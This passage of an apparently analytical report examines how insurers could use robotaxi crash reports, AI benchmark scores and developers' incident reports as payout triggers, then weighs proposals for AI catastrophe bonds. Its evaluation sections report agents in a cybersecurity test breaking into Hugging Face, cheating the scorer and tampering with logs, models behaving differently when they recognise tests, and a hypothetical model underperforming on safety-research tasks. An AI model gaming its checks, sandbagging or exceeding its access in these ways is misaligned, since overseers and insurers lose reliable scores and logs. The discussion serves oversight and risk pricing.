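A count also means little without mileage, because a company that doubles its fleet will have roughly twice as many crashes. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios. In 2025 NHTSA planned a permanent rule that might require mileage and fleet numbers, according to Mondaq. Until such a rule exists, a national crash-rate trigger would depend on mileage figures that the insured supplies. An insured that overstated its mileage by 25% would lower its calculated crash rate by 20%.

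Location changes the rate as well. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, divided Waymo's reported crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 by estimated mileage. IIHS compared the more serious crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) gives the results:

| City | Reported crashes per million miles (Jang) | Police-reportable crash rate compared with human drivers (IIHS) |
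|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 10.15 | 4% higher, from a small sample |

Ten million miles would produce about 29 reported crashes at the Phoenix rate and about 102 at the Austin rate. An operator could therefore change a national total substantially by choosing where to expand, even if it had no intention of gaming it. A human benchmark for each city would correct for much of this. San Francisco and Los Angeles have almost the same raw rate, but Waymo compares much better with human drivers in Los Angeles. The two studies cover different periods and types of crash, so the comparison is rough.

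### Late reports from Tesla

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. The agency said the cause was a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025). The next month NHTSA sent Tesla formal questions (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). No outcome appears to be public.

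Late crash reports can change a payout even when the delay is unintentional. Suppose a policy pays if a company reports at least 12 serious crashes in a calendar year. If 14 happen but three are reported the following spring, the count is 11 and the policy pays nothing. The contract should therefore count crashes by the date they happened and allow time for late reports, although this delays payment.

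NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late reports, so one report that is 180 days late could in theory cost about $5 million. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

### What an incomplete report cost Cruise

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

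Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff played a video of the crash in meetings with officials, but Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The facts about Colorado's rain gauges also emerged when two agencies talked to each other.

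The consequences came over the next year:

| Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

The fines total about $2.1 million. Suppose an honest report would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and an incomplete one has an even chance of going undetected. The expected fine for an incomplete report is then about $1 million, far too little to deter the company from filing one.

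Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. Concealment was only part of the cause. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, and General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. The case shows that a regulator's power to close a business is a much stronger threat than a fine, although even that threat did not get a complete report from Cruise.

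### Claims against Waymo

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party liability claims, which people outside the insured company make when they blame it for damage or injury. They counted claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) explains that the human baseline came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. There was also a baseline for newer cars with driver-assistance features. The rates for human drivers in the first row below are implied by Waymo's counts and the published reductions:

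| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims expected from human drivers over the same distance | About 75 | About 25 |
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Reduction compared with all drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Reduction compared with drivers of newer cars | 86% | 90% |

The injury figure is based on only two claims, and one more would have lowered the reduction from 92% to 88%. Assuming the human baseline is exact, a standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 71% to 99%. Waymo is clearly better than the baseline, but an insurer could not tell from these data whether to expect one injury claim or seven over the next 25 million miles.

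Waymo also took part in the study. The closest to a later independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which used crash reports instead of claims. It reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and ConsumerAffairs gives a reduction of 81% for injury crashes. Both studies favour Waymo, but the size of the difference depends on the measure used.

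Claims are much rarer than crash reports. Per million miles, Jang compares about 0.43 claims with more than five reported crashes. Crash reports include collisions in which the robotaxi was not at fault, whereas a claim requires someone to blame the robotaxi. Claims therefore match a liability insurer's losses better than crash reports do, but they measure harm to the public less completely, because some injured people never claim.

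### Why strangers' claims are harder to move

When a robotaxi damages someone's car, the owner doesn't work for the developer and can get money by filing a claim. The traders who lost money on the Paris temperature bets had a similar reason to complain. When a disengagement happens, the company may be the only one who knows about it.

The developer can still influence the claim count after a third party complains. If a high count would hurt it, it can pay for a dented bumper directly and ask the owner not to file a claim. If it would receive the payout, it can encourage claims and accept doubtful ones. For example, if a policy pays the developer $20 million after five paid injury claims and it has had four, accepting a doubtful $100,000 claim would trigger the $20 million payout.

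The contract can reduce both problems by counting every written demand for compensation, whether or not the developer pays it. But this would also count groundless demands, and a dishonest developer could arrange some. Requiring a minimum severity, confirmed by medical or repair records, would exclude many of them. The insurer could also compare the claims with NHTSA's crash reports, since a claim counts as notice of a crash under the federal order. A serious injury claim without a matching report would be a reason to investigate.

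Delay is harder to avoid. California generally gives an injured person two years to sue, so the claim count for a one-year policy might not be final until two years after the policy ends. By then the developer may have replaced the software several times. An earlier cutoff would speed up payment but reward a developer for drawing out talks with claimants until the date has passed.

Low counts also make a trigger insensitive. Suppose a fleet is expected to have two injury claims over 25 million miles, and the policy pays if there are five or more. Assuming claims are independent, the policy will pay by chance about 5% of the time. If the cars become twice as dangerous, the expected number rises to four, but the chance of a payout is still only about 37%. With ten times the mileage and a threshold of 28 claims, the chance of a false payout would again be about 5%, but the policy would pay about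 98% of the time if the cars became twice as dangerous.

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by February 2026, so a trigger for its whole fleet may now be practical. A trigger for one city or software version would still have little data behind it. Actuaries deal with this by blending a city's own record with the overall average. Even with 74 reported crashes in Austin, Jang's calculation gives the city's own rate of 10.15 a weight of only 0.115 and the average of 5.59 the rest:

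0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 crashes per million miles.

A new city has no crash record of its own, so Jang's model predicts Miami's rate from how closely its streets and traffic resemble those of the other four cities. The 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimate, 0.68, is lower than the rate in any city where Waymo's crashes were counted, apparently because it leaves out the effect of the software version that nearly all the cars use. Claims are rarer than crashes, so an insurer pricing a claims trigger for Miami would rely mostly on the model.

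## AI evaluation scores and developers' own incident reports as triggers

Claims are a weaker source of data for general-purpose AI than for robotaxis. A driver hit by a robotaxi knows whom to claim from, but a company that loses money through a mistake in AI-written code may never trace the loss to the model. An insurer therefore has to rely mostly on scores from standard tests, known as evaluations or benchmarks, and on the incidents that developers report. Developers have some control over both, as robotaxi companies do over crash reports. The models can also interfere with the tests.

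### Picking the best score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that started in 2023. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first quarter of 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

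To measure the effect of this, they entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from testing more versions, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

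A rough calculation shows how much of the gain could be luck. The margin of error on the identical copies was about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. On average, the highest score among N identical copies exceeds the model's true score by 11 × c, where c is about 0.56 for two copies and 2.0 for 27. So 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points, enough to raise the win rate against an equal model from 50% to 53%. Any larger gain must come from real differences between the versions.

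Choosing the better of two different versions is ordinary product development and may well give users a chatbot they like more. But an insurer cares how often the chatbot fails, and a vote for the nicer answer is poor evidence of that. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks.

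Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper. They asked the organisers to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions per company at a time. The organisers disputed the study and defended private testing, but said they would revise how they choose which models to show.

The developer in the first section did the same thing by running a test ten times and sending the insurer the best result. Suppose the true error rate is 6% and each run uses fresh questions. The lowest error rate in ten runs would average about 3% on a 150-question test, 4.9% on a 1,000-question test and 5.6% on a 10,000-question test. A longer test therefore removes most of the benefit of picking the best run. It doesn't help if the developer tests one version and sells another, and Singh and colleagues found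 no guarantee that the leaderboard version matched the public one. An insurer would have to test the version customers use and count every run.

### From one try to sixteen

Even a score that no one has gamed may not match how a customer uses the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The chance that they would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each averaged 85.8%, so they would make at least one mistake in about one family in seven.

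Occasional mistakes sharply lower the score on the stricter measure. The researchers collected six answers to each question. If c of the six are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). One wrong answer in six lowers that chance from 100% to 33%. The family's score is the product of the results for its four variants.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
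|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. The measured rates are much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Most of an insurer's customers may therefore see no failures, while a few whose work involves one of those questions see the same failure repeatedly.

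Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three. An insurer that spreads its policies across several AI companies may therefore be less diversified than it thinks.

Single-try scores still seem usable for pricing. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate was four times GPT-6.2 Astra's on a single try and almost five times on all 16 tries, so either measure would imply a similar ratio between their premiums. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol swap ranks between the two measures, but the differences between them are tiny. A later section covers another pricing use, a proposal to set bond coupons from a safety index. A payout threshold is harder to set, because "95% correct" is almost meaningless until the contract specifies how many tries count and how much the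 questions may vary.

These figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The researchers keep 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. They work for Google, which makes some of the models, and used a Gemini model for grading, although OpenAI's models took the top two places.

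The score also depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right 80.5% of the time and generated an average of 6,616 tokens (fragments of words) before each answer. At low effort, it used 29 tokens and the rate fell to 63.1%. Unless the policy specified the setting, a developer could earn a low premium at high effort and then serve customers at low effort without lying.

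### Models that respond to being tested

Measuring rainfall doesn't change it, but an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025 OpenAI and the research group Apollo trained two models to stop withholding or distorting information that mattered to their tasks. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that such behaviour fell about 30-fold. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, which made it hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

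Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of cases that look like tests and 6% of real ones. An insurer that relies on the test will charge about a third of what it should, and repeating the test won't reveal the higher error rate.

Agents can also attack the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheats, sometimes tampering with logs.

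Accounts of the agents' goal differ. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the goal was to steal solutions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the investigators' view that the goal was mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

The condition in the first section, Δp × B > C + q × F, assumes that somebody weighs the payout against the penalty, but in this case no person at OpenAI chose to distort the score. The threat of forfeiting a payout can give a company reason to guard its tests better, but it doesn't directly deter an agent. A standard fraud exclusion might not apply, since no employee committed fraud. An AI insurance policy would need to state whether a reading still counts if the model corrupted it, and the insurer would want its own copy of the logs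 where the agents can't reach it.

Those agents were trying to raise their scores, which would hide failures. A model could also lower its score by putting less effort into some kinds of work. Suppose it completes 90% of tasks that the instructions present as product development, but only 80% of matched tasks presented as safety research. If a policy paid whenever completion fell below 85%, whether it paid could depend on how the instructions described the tasks.

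Tests also miss failures even when there is no attempt to hide them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that, when staff used it, failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and restored limited access. An insurer relying only on the earlier scores would not have known about these failures, which is a reason to look at incident reports as well.

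### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

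These reporting duties suit a regulator better than an insurance contract. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its annual summaries are anonymous and aggregated, so investors in a bond tied to the reports could not check the number of incidents.

Many incidents also fall outside the definitions. SB 53, for example, covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, but one designed to test hacking skill rather than deception, so a developer could argue either way about whether it qualified. With a payout at stake, the developer would probably choose the more profitable answer. The dispute would resemble the one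 over Mariah Re's "metro" storms, except that here the insured would classify the event first.

Penalties differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, less than half of what Cruise paid in fines for its incomplete crash reports. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

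Even a large fine can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. According to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use, that it had not noticed earlier. Because of the gap, the company revised a past rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse. The gap may not have been a reportable incident under either law, but it shows how long a failure can go unnoticed, even at a company that publishes unusually detailed risk reports. A one-year policy could have nearly expired in that time.

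Poor detection can also make the trend in reported incidents misleading. Suppose a developer has 40 serious incidents in a year and notices half of them, so it reports 20. The next year it improves its monitoring, has 30 incidents and notices 80%, so it reports 24. A policy that pays out at 22 or more reports would pay only in the second, safer year. If the premium rose with the number of reports, the developer would pay more after improving its monitoring.

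Nobody can calculate what share of incidents developers report, because the true total is unknown. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of further cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### An acceleration of 1.97

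The clearest recent example of a developer's number falling near a threshold comes from Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for progress in AI research "dramatically accelerated" by AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

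In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

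METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public version was therefore literally defensible but understated the acceleration. If a $100 million payout had depended on the figure, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have decided all of it, just as a few millibars separated Hurricane Beryl from Jamaica's trigger.

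A gradual payout would reduce the effect of small errors, but it would not solve this problem because the estimates are too uncertain. Suppose a bond starts to pay at an acceleration of 1.5 and pays in full at 2.5. It would pay 47% at 1.97 and 53% at 2.03. But METR's main analysis of benchmark scores in October gave 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which covers every payout from zero to full. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

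The words "or expects" create another difficulty, because a contract using that definition could pay out on the company's own forecast. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Faster research is also not a loss in itself, so the basis risk would be very large.

### What outside evaluators can see

These cases also provide the best argument for using developers' data, because they show that outsiders with access to a developer's records and staff do find problems and publish them. METR found the understatement because Anthropic showed it the private report, scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and let it interview staff. OpenAI let investigators work on its premises for a total of six days after the Hugging Face incident, according to the statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent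 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Outside reviewers have criticised a company's reasoning as well as its numbers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

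But the terms of access would need to change before an evaluator could act as a calculation agent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That may be a good reason, but bondholders who lost money would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of another October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions to that review, and METR did not change its conclusions.

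So far, companies have given evaluators access voluntarily, with no payout at stake. After an earlier pilot, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A company that expected to lose $100 million from an evaluator's finding might share fewer documents or stop inviting evaluators.

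An insurance contract could require the developer to show everything, under a confidentiality agreement, to an evaluator whom the insurer chooses and pays. The public could see a redacted version, and a panel with the same access as the evaluator could hear appeals. The contract would also need a rule for a developer that refuses access. If the developer receives the payout, refusal can forfeit the claim. If the payout goes to people the model has harmed, forfeiture would reward the developer for refusing, so the contract should treat a refusal as if the model had crossed the threshold.

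## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

Two proposals published in 2026 would use catastrophe bonds to pay for AI failures and give safer developers cheaper cover. In one, an outside safety index sets the price each developer pays. In the other, each developer writes its own trigger and investors price it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have issued or marketed either kind of bond.

### Developers as sponsors

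Reti and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil made the first proposal in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They argue that ordinary liability insurance cannot cover an extreme event, such as an AI-run cyberattack that damages the power grid, because there is no loss history and one event could cost more than any single insurer can pay. Under their proposal, a developer would sponsor a bond and pay investors a coupon, much as an insurer does for hurricanes. Developers might buy this cover voluntarily because some already face lawsuits, or regulators could make it a condition of a licence.

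Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 for bearing that risk:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The coupon is therefore 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% at the low end and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14% at the high end. They think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would support $500 million of cover at a 10% coupon and about $357 million at 14%, which they round to $350–500 million. With regulation and wider participation, they expect this to reach $3–5 billion within years.

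Their multiple is not the market's usual one. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* divides the whole spread by the expected loss, which makes Reti and Weil's coupon 5 to 7 times expected loss. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* gives recent multiples from the rating agency AM Best, and Evans (2026), in *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*, describes a bond covering US terrorism with an expected loss of 2.16% and a spread of 6%. Applying each multiple to a 2% expected loss gives a range of prices for the same AI cover:

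| Priced like | Spread divided by expected loss | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US terrorism bond, 2026 | 2.8 | 5.6% | $900 million |
| The average property bond, 2025 | 2.97 | 5.9% | $842 million |
| Reti and Weil's estimate | 5–7 | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| Beazley's latest cyber bond | 5.1–8.5 | 10.2–17% | $294–490 million |
| Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds | 10.5–11.3 | 21–22.6% | $221–238 million |

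Reti and Weil's price is close to what an established cyber sponsor now pays. A first AI bond would probably be priced more like the 2024 cyber bonds, so $220–240 million may be a better estimate of the coverage the same premium would buy.

The 2% is the weakest number, because Reti and Weil estimate it without deriving it from data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the insurance risks in software subscriptions, finds no loss history for measuring how AI catastrophes cluster, only analogues such as cloud outages. Experience would correct a wrong estimate slowly. A bond with a 2% chance of paying out each year has an 82% chance of going ten years without a payout, and if the true annual chance is 6%, that figure is still 54%.

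Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. Even the larger sum, $500 million, would cover only half a percent of that. Investors could supply more, since Artemis counted $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of June 2026.

A rich developer might also prefer to skip the bond and put $100 million of its own money into Treasury bills held in trust for claims. If its capital costs 12% a year and the bills pay 4%, this costs $8 million a year, plus an expected loss of $2 million. The $10 million total equals the lowest coupon in Reti and Weil's range. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the same problem for compulsory liability insurance: the largest AI firms would insure themselves if the law accepted captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A rule requiring bonds would have to exclude self-insurance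 if it was meant to ensure outside scrutiny.

### What a better safety score is worth

Reti and Weil care at least as much about prevention as about compensation. They propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices that would be used only for pricing. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that rises as the rating worsens. They suggest that an industry body or standards authority could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute.

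The proposals don't specify how large the surcharge would be. If the coupon were 14% for the worst score and 10% for the best, moving from worst to best would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover, or $12 million over three years.

The coupon saving rewards gaming the index as well as improving safety. Suppose the saving is $4 million a year, a real improvement costs $10 million a year, and tuning a model to the index's tests costs $500,000. The improvement loses $6 million a year, while tuning gains $3.5 million, minus the expected penalty for getting caught. A developer that considers only the coupon will therefore tune the model to the tests.

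But $4 million is trivial for the companies Reti and Weil have in mind. Trout and colleagues cite a June 2026 report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or $4 million every 45 minutes. The surcharge alone seems unlikely to change how such a company trains its models, or to tempt it into an elaborate fraud. If the market grew to $5 billion, each of five developers might have $1 billion of cover and $40 million a year at stake, which would be a stronger incentive both to change its training and to commit fraud.

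A developer's score on a public index would also matter outside the bond. If a good score helped the developer win one contract with a profit of $50 million, that profit would be more than twelve times the coupon saving. Regulators might use the score too. The reward for gaming the index could therefore grow much faster than the amount of insurance.

Bond investors would provide some protection against this. Because they receive the surcharge, they would lose money from an inflated score and so have a reason to check for it. But they would also gain from an unfairly low score as long as no catastrophe followed, and they could check only what the developer or the index's compiler let them see.

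### Technical events, courts and escrow

Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. Court-awarded damages are an accurate but slow measure. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold without authorisation, allows fast payment if someone can define the event well. The third trigger, total AI-attributed losses across the industry, avoids arguments over which company was at fault but weakens each developer's incentive to reduce its own risk. If five developers each contribute 0.4 percentage points to a 2% yearly chance of a payout, one that halves its own risk lowers the shared chance only to 1.8%.

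They suggest that an early bond might combine the first two triggers. A specified technical failure would move the collateral into escrow, to be paid out after a court confirmed liability. This has an advantage over a purely technical trigger, because a developer that staged or exaggerated a failure would collect nothing without a judgment against it.

Because of the court condition, the money from a bond due in 2030 might stay in escrow until a judgment in 2034. At a 10% coupon, four more years of payments on a $100 million bond come to $40 million. Either the developer keeps paying the coupon, or investors charge from the start for the possible delay.

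Many lawsuits also end in settlements without a finding of liability. If settlements don't count, the developer pays its victims itself while investors get their principal back. If they do count, the developer can agree to generous settlements that investors fund. Reti and Weil also don't say how much a judgment would release. If a finding of liability released a preset $100 million and the court awarded $60 million in damages, the developer would gain $40 million by losing. Capping the payout at the damages would fix that, but it would turn the bond into indemnity cover with an extra technical condition.

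One reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter called the trigger conditions "hand wavy" and asked what it means for an AI to control resources if they are in a fund under the name of a person it has manipulated. The same reader asked how to treat an AI that tricks a human into helping it, or several AIs from different companies acting together. These seem the right questions, because a court would have to answer them before money left escrow. Another reader objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts and no industry. A bond would be useless for compensation in that case. Reti and Weil hope that lower coupons for safer developers would make such a catastrophe less likely, but that depends entirely on the index.

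### Losses that come with a market crash

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. Reti and Weil acknowledge that AI bonds would lack this advantage, since an AI disaster large enough to trigger a payout would probably send AI shares down sharply. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so the losses could spread well beyond a few technology funds.

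An investor might hold $95 million in shares and $5 million in a catastrophe bond. If a hurricane makes the bond worthless and shares hold steady, the investor loses $5 million. If an AI catastrophe makes the bond worthless and shares fall by 20%, the investor loses $24 million. An AI catastrophe bond therefore has to pay more than a hurricane bond with the same expected loss to be worth holding.

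Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hold the bond and bet against technology shares at the same time. The bet pays off in a crash but can be expensive otherwise. For example, an investor might earn $1.2 million in a year from a $10 million bond and sell $10 million of AI shares short. If there is no catastrophe and the shares rise by 15%, the investor loses $1.5 million on the short sale and ends the year $300,000 down.

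Ery and Koch also mention a "hybrid" catastrophe bond, which Barrieu and Loubergé proposed in 2009 to protect investors against a stock market crash. For hurricanes, this protection need not interfere much with the sponsor's cover, because hurricanes and crashes rarely coincide. But an AI catastrophe and a crash would tend to happen together, so somebody would have to compensate investors just when the sponsor needed their money.

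The correlation is also an argument for bonds. Trout and colleagues warn that even insurers with no direct AI exposure could suffer investment losses in an AI-led crash, whereas a bond's collateral, already held in safe assets, would still be available.

### Triggers written by the issuer

The second proposal, for "AI risk bonds", covers failures of current systems instead of extreme catastrophes, such as a model exploiting a loophole in its instructions or repeatedly giving confident wrong answers where accuracy matters. It does not list payout triggers, on the grounds that any fixed list would soon be out of date. Each developer would define its own trigger before the bond sale. If the trigger event occurred, the investors' principal would go to the victims.

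Investors are meant to hold the developer to account by demanding a higher yield for riskier systems. The proposal includes a supporting model of how the market would set the yield.

Let Z be the system's impact on the world, positive for benefit and negative for harm. Investors don't know Z, but they believe it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with its centre at μ and a width that depends on s. They lose all their principal if Z falls to a negative threshold τ or below. The chance of that is

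p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

An investor with one dollar can buy a safe asset that returns r, or the bond, which returns R if nothing triggers it and zero otherwise. The investor's satisfaction from ending with wealth w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. Competition moves R until the two choices are equally attractive:

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR))

Solving for the extra yield gives

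R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p × e^(ar))].

A solution exists only if p is below e^(−ar). Above that, nobody buys the bond at any yield.

The first proposition is that R falls as μ rises. A developer that makes its system more beneficial on average moves the whole curve away from the threshold and pays less. The second is that R rises with s if and only if τ is below μ. When investors expect an outcome better than the threshold, greater uncertainty puts more of the curve in the disastrous tail. So a developer that reduces s by making its system easier to understand should also pay less.

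These figures use a = 1 and r = 1.04, with invented units for the impact:

| Case | Chance of loss, p | Extra yield |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: μ = 0, s = 1, τ = −4 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Better average impact: μ = 1 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| More uncertainty: s = 1.25 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Trigger harder to meet: τ = −6 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| As at the start, but half of all qualifying failures stay hidden | 0.9% | 1.7% |

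Some evidence supports the second proposition. AM Best thinks sponsors' openness about their portfolios and models may have done more to lower cyber bond multiples than the novelty wearing off.

But disclosure can also reveal bad news. Suppose investors start with μ = 1 and s = 1.25, and the developer then publishes test results that reduce s to 1 but also lower μ to 0. The chance of a loss is 1.8% both before and after, so the developer gains nothing by publishing. If the results had been slightly worse, publishing them would have left it worse off.

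### What the model leaves out

This model's trigger is Z itself, the system's true impact, so nobody has to measure it, report it or decide which harms count. The model therefore assumes there is no basis risk or manipulation, which makes it a poor guide to whether a real trigger would work.

A real bond would pay out based on a measured quantity, which could miss some failures. In the last row of the table, half of all qualifying failures never come to light, so investors face roughly half the risk and accept roughly half the yield. Even investors who know that a developer hides its failures will charge it less, because they lose money only when the trigger fires.

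Letting issuers write the trigger has the same flaw. The proposers expect investors to demand a higher yield if a trigger is too lenient, too narrow or too vague. This is plausible for vague triggers, since investors may fear an unfavourable ruling, but the model implies that narrow triggers lower the yield. Moving τ from −4 to −6 makes a payout much rarer and cuts the extra yield from 3.4% to 0.5%. A narrow trigger hurts future victims, who aren't bidding for the bond. Olga Jonas complained that terms attractive to investors made the pandemic bonds less likely to pay out, and the same complaint applies here.

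Paying victims removes the developer's reason to fake a failure, but the developer still has a reason to hide one. Somebody would also have to assess claims after the bond had paid to get the money to the right people, because an event such as "sustained hallucinations" doesn't identify who relied on the answers or what they lost.

### Rotating auditors

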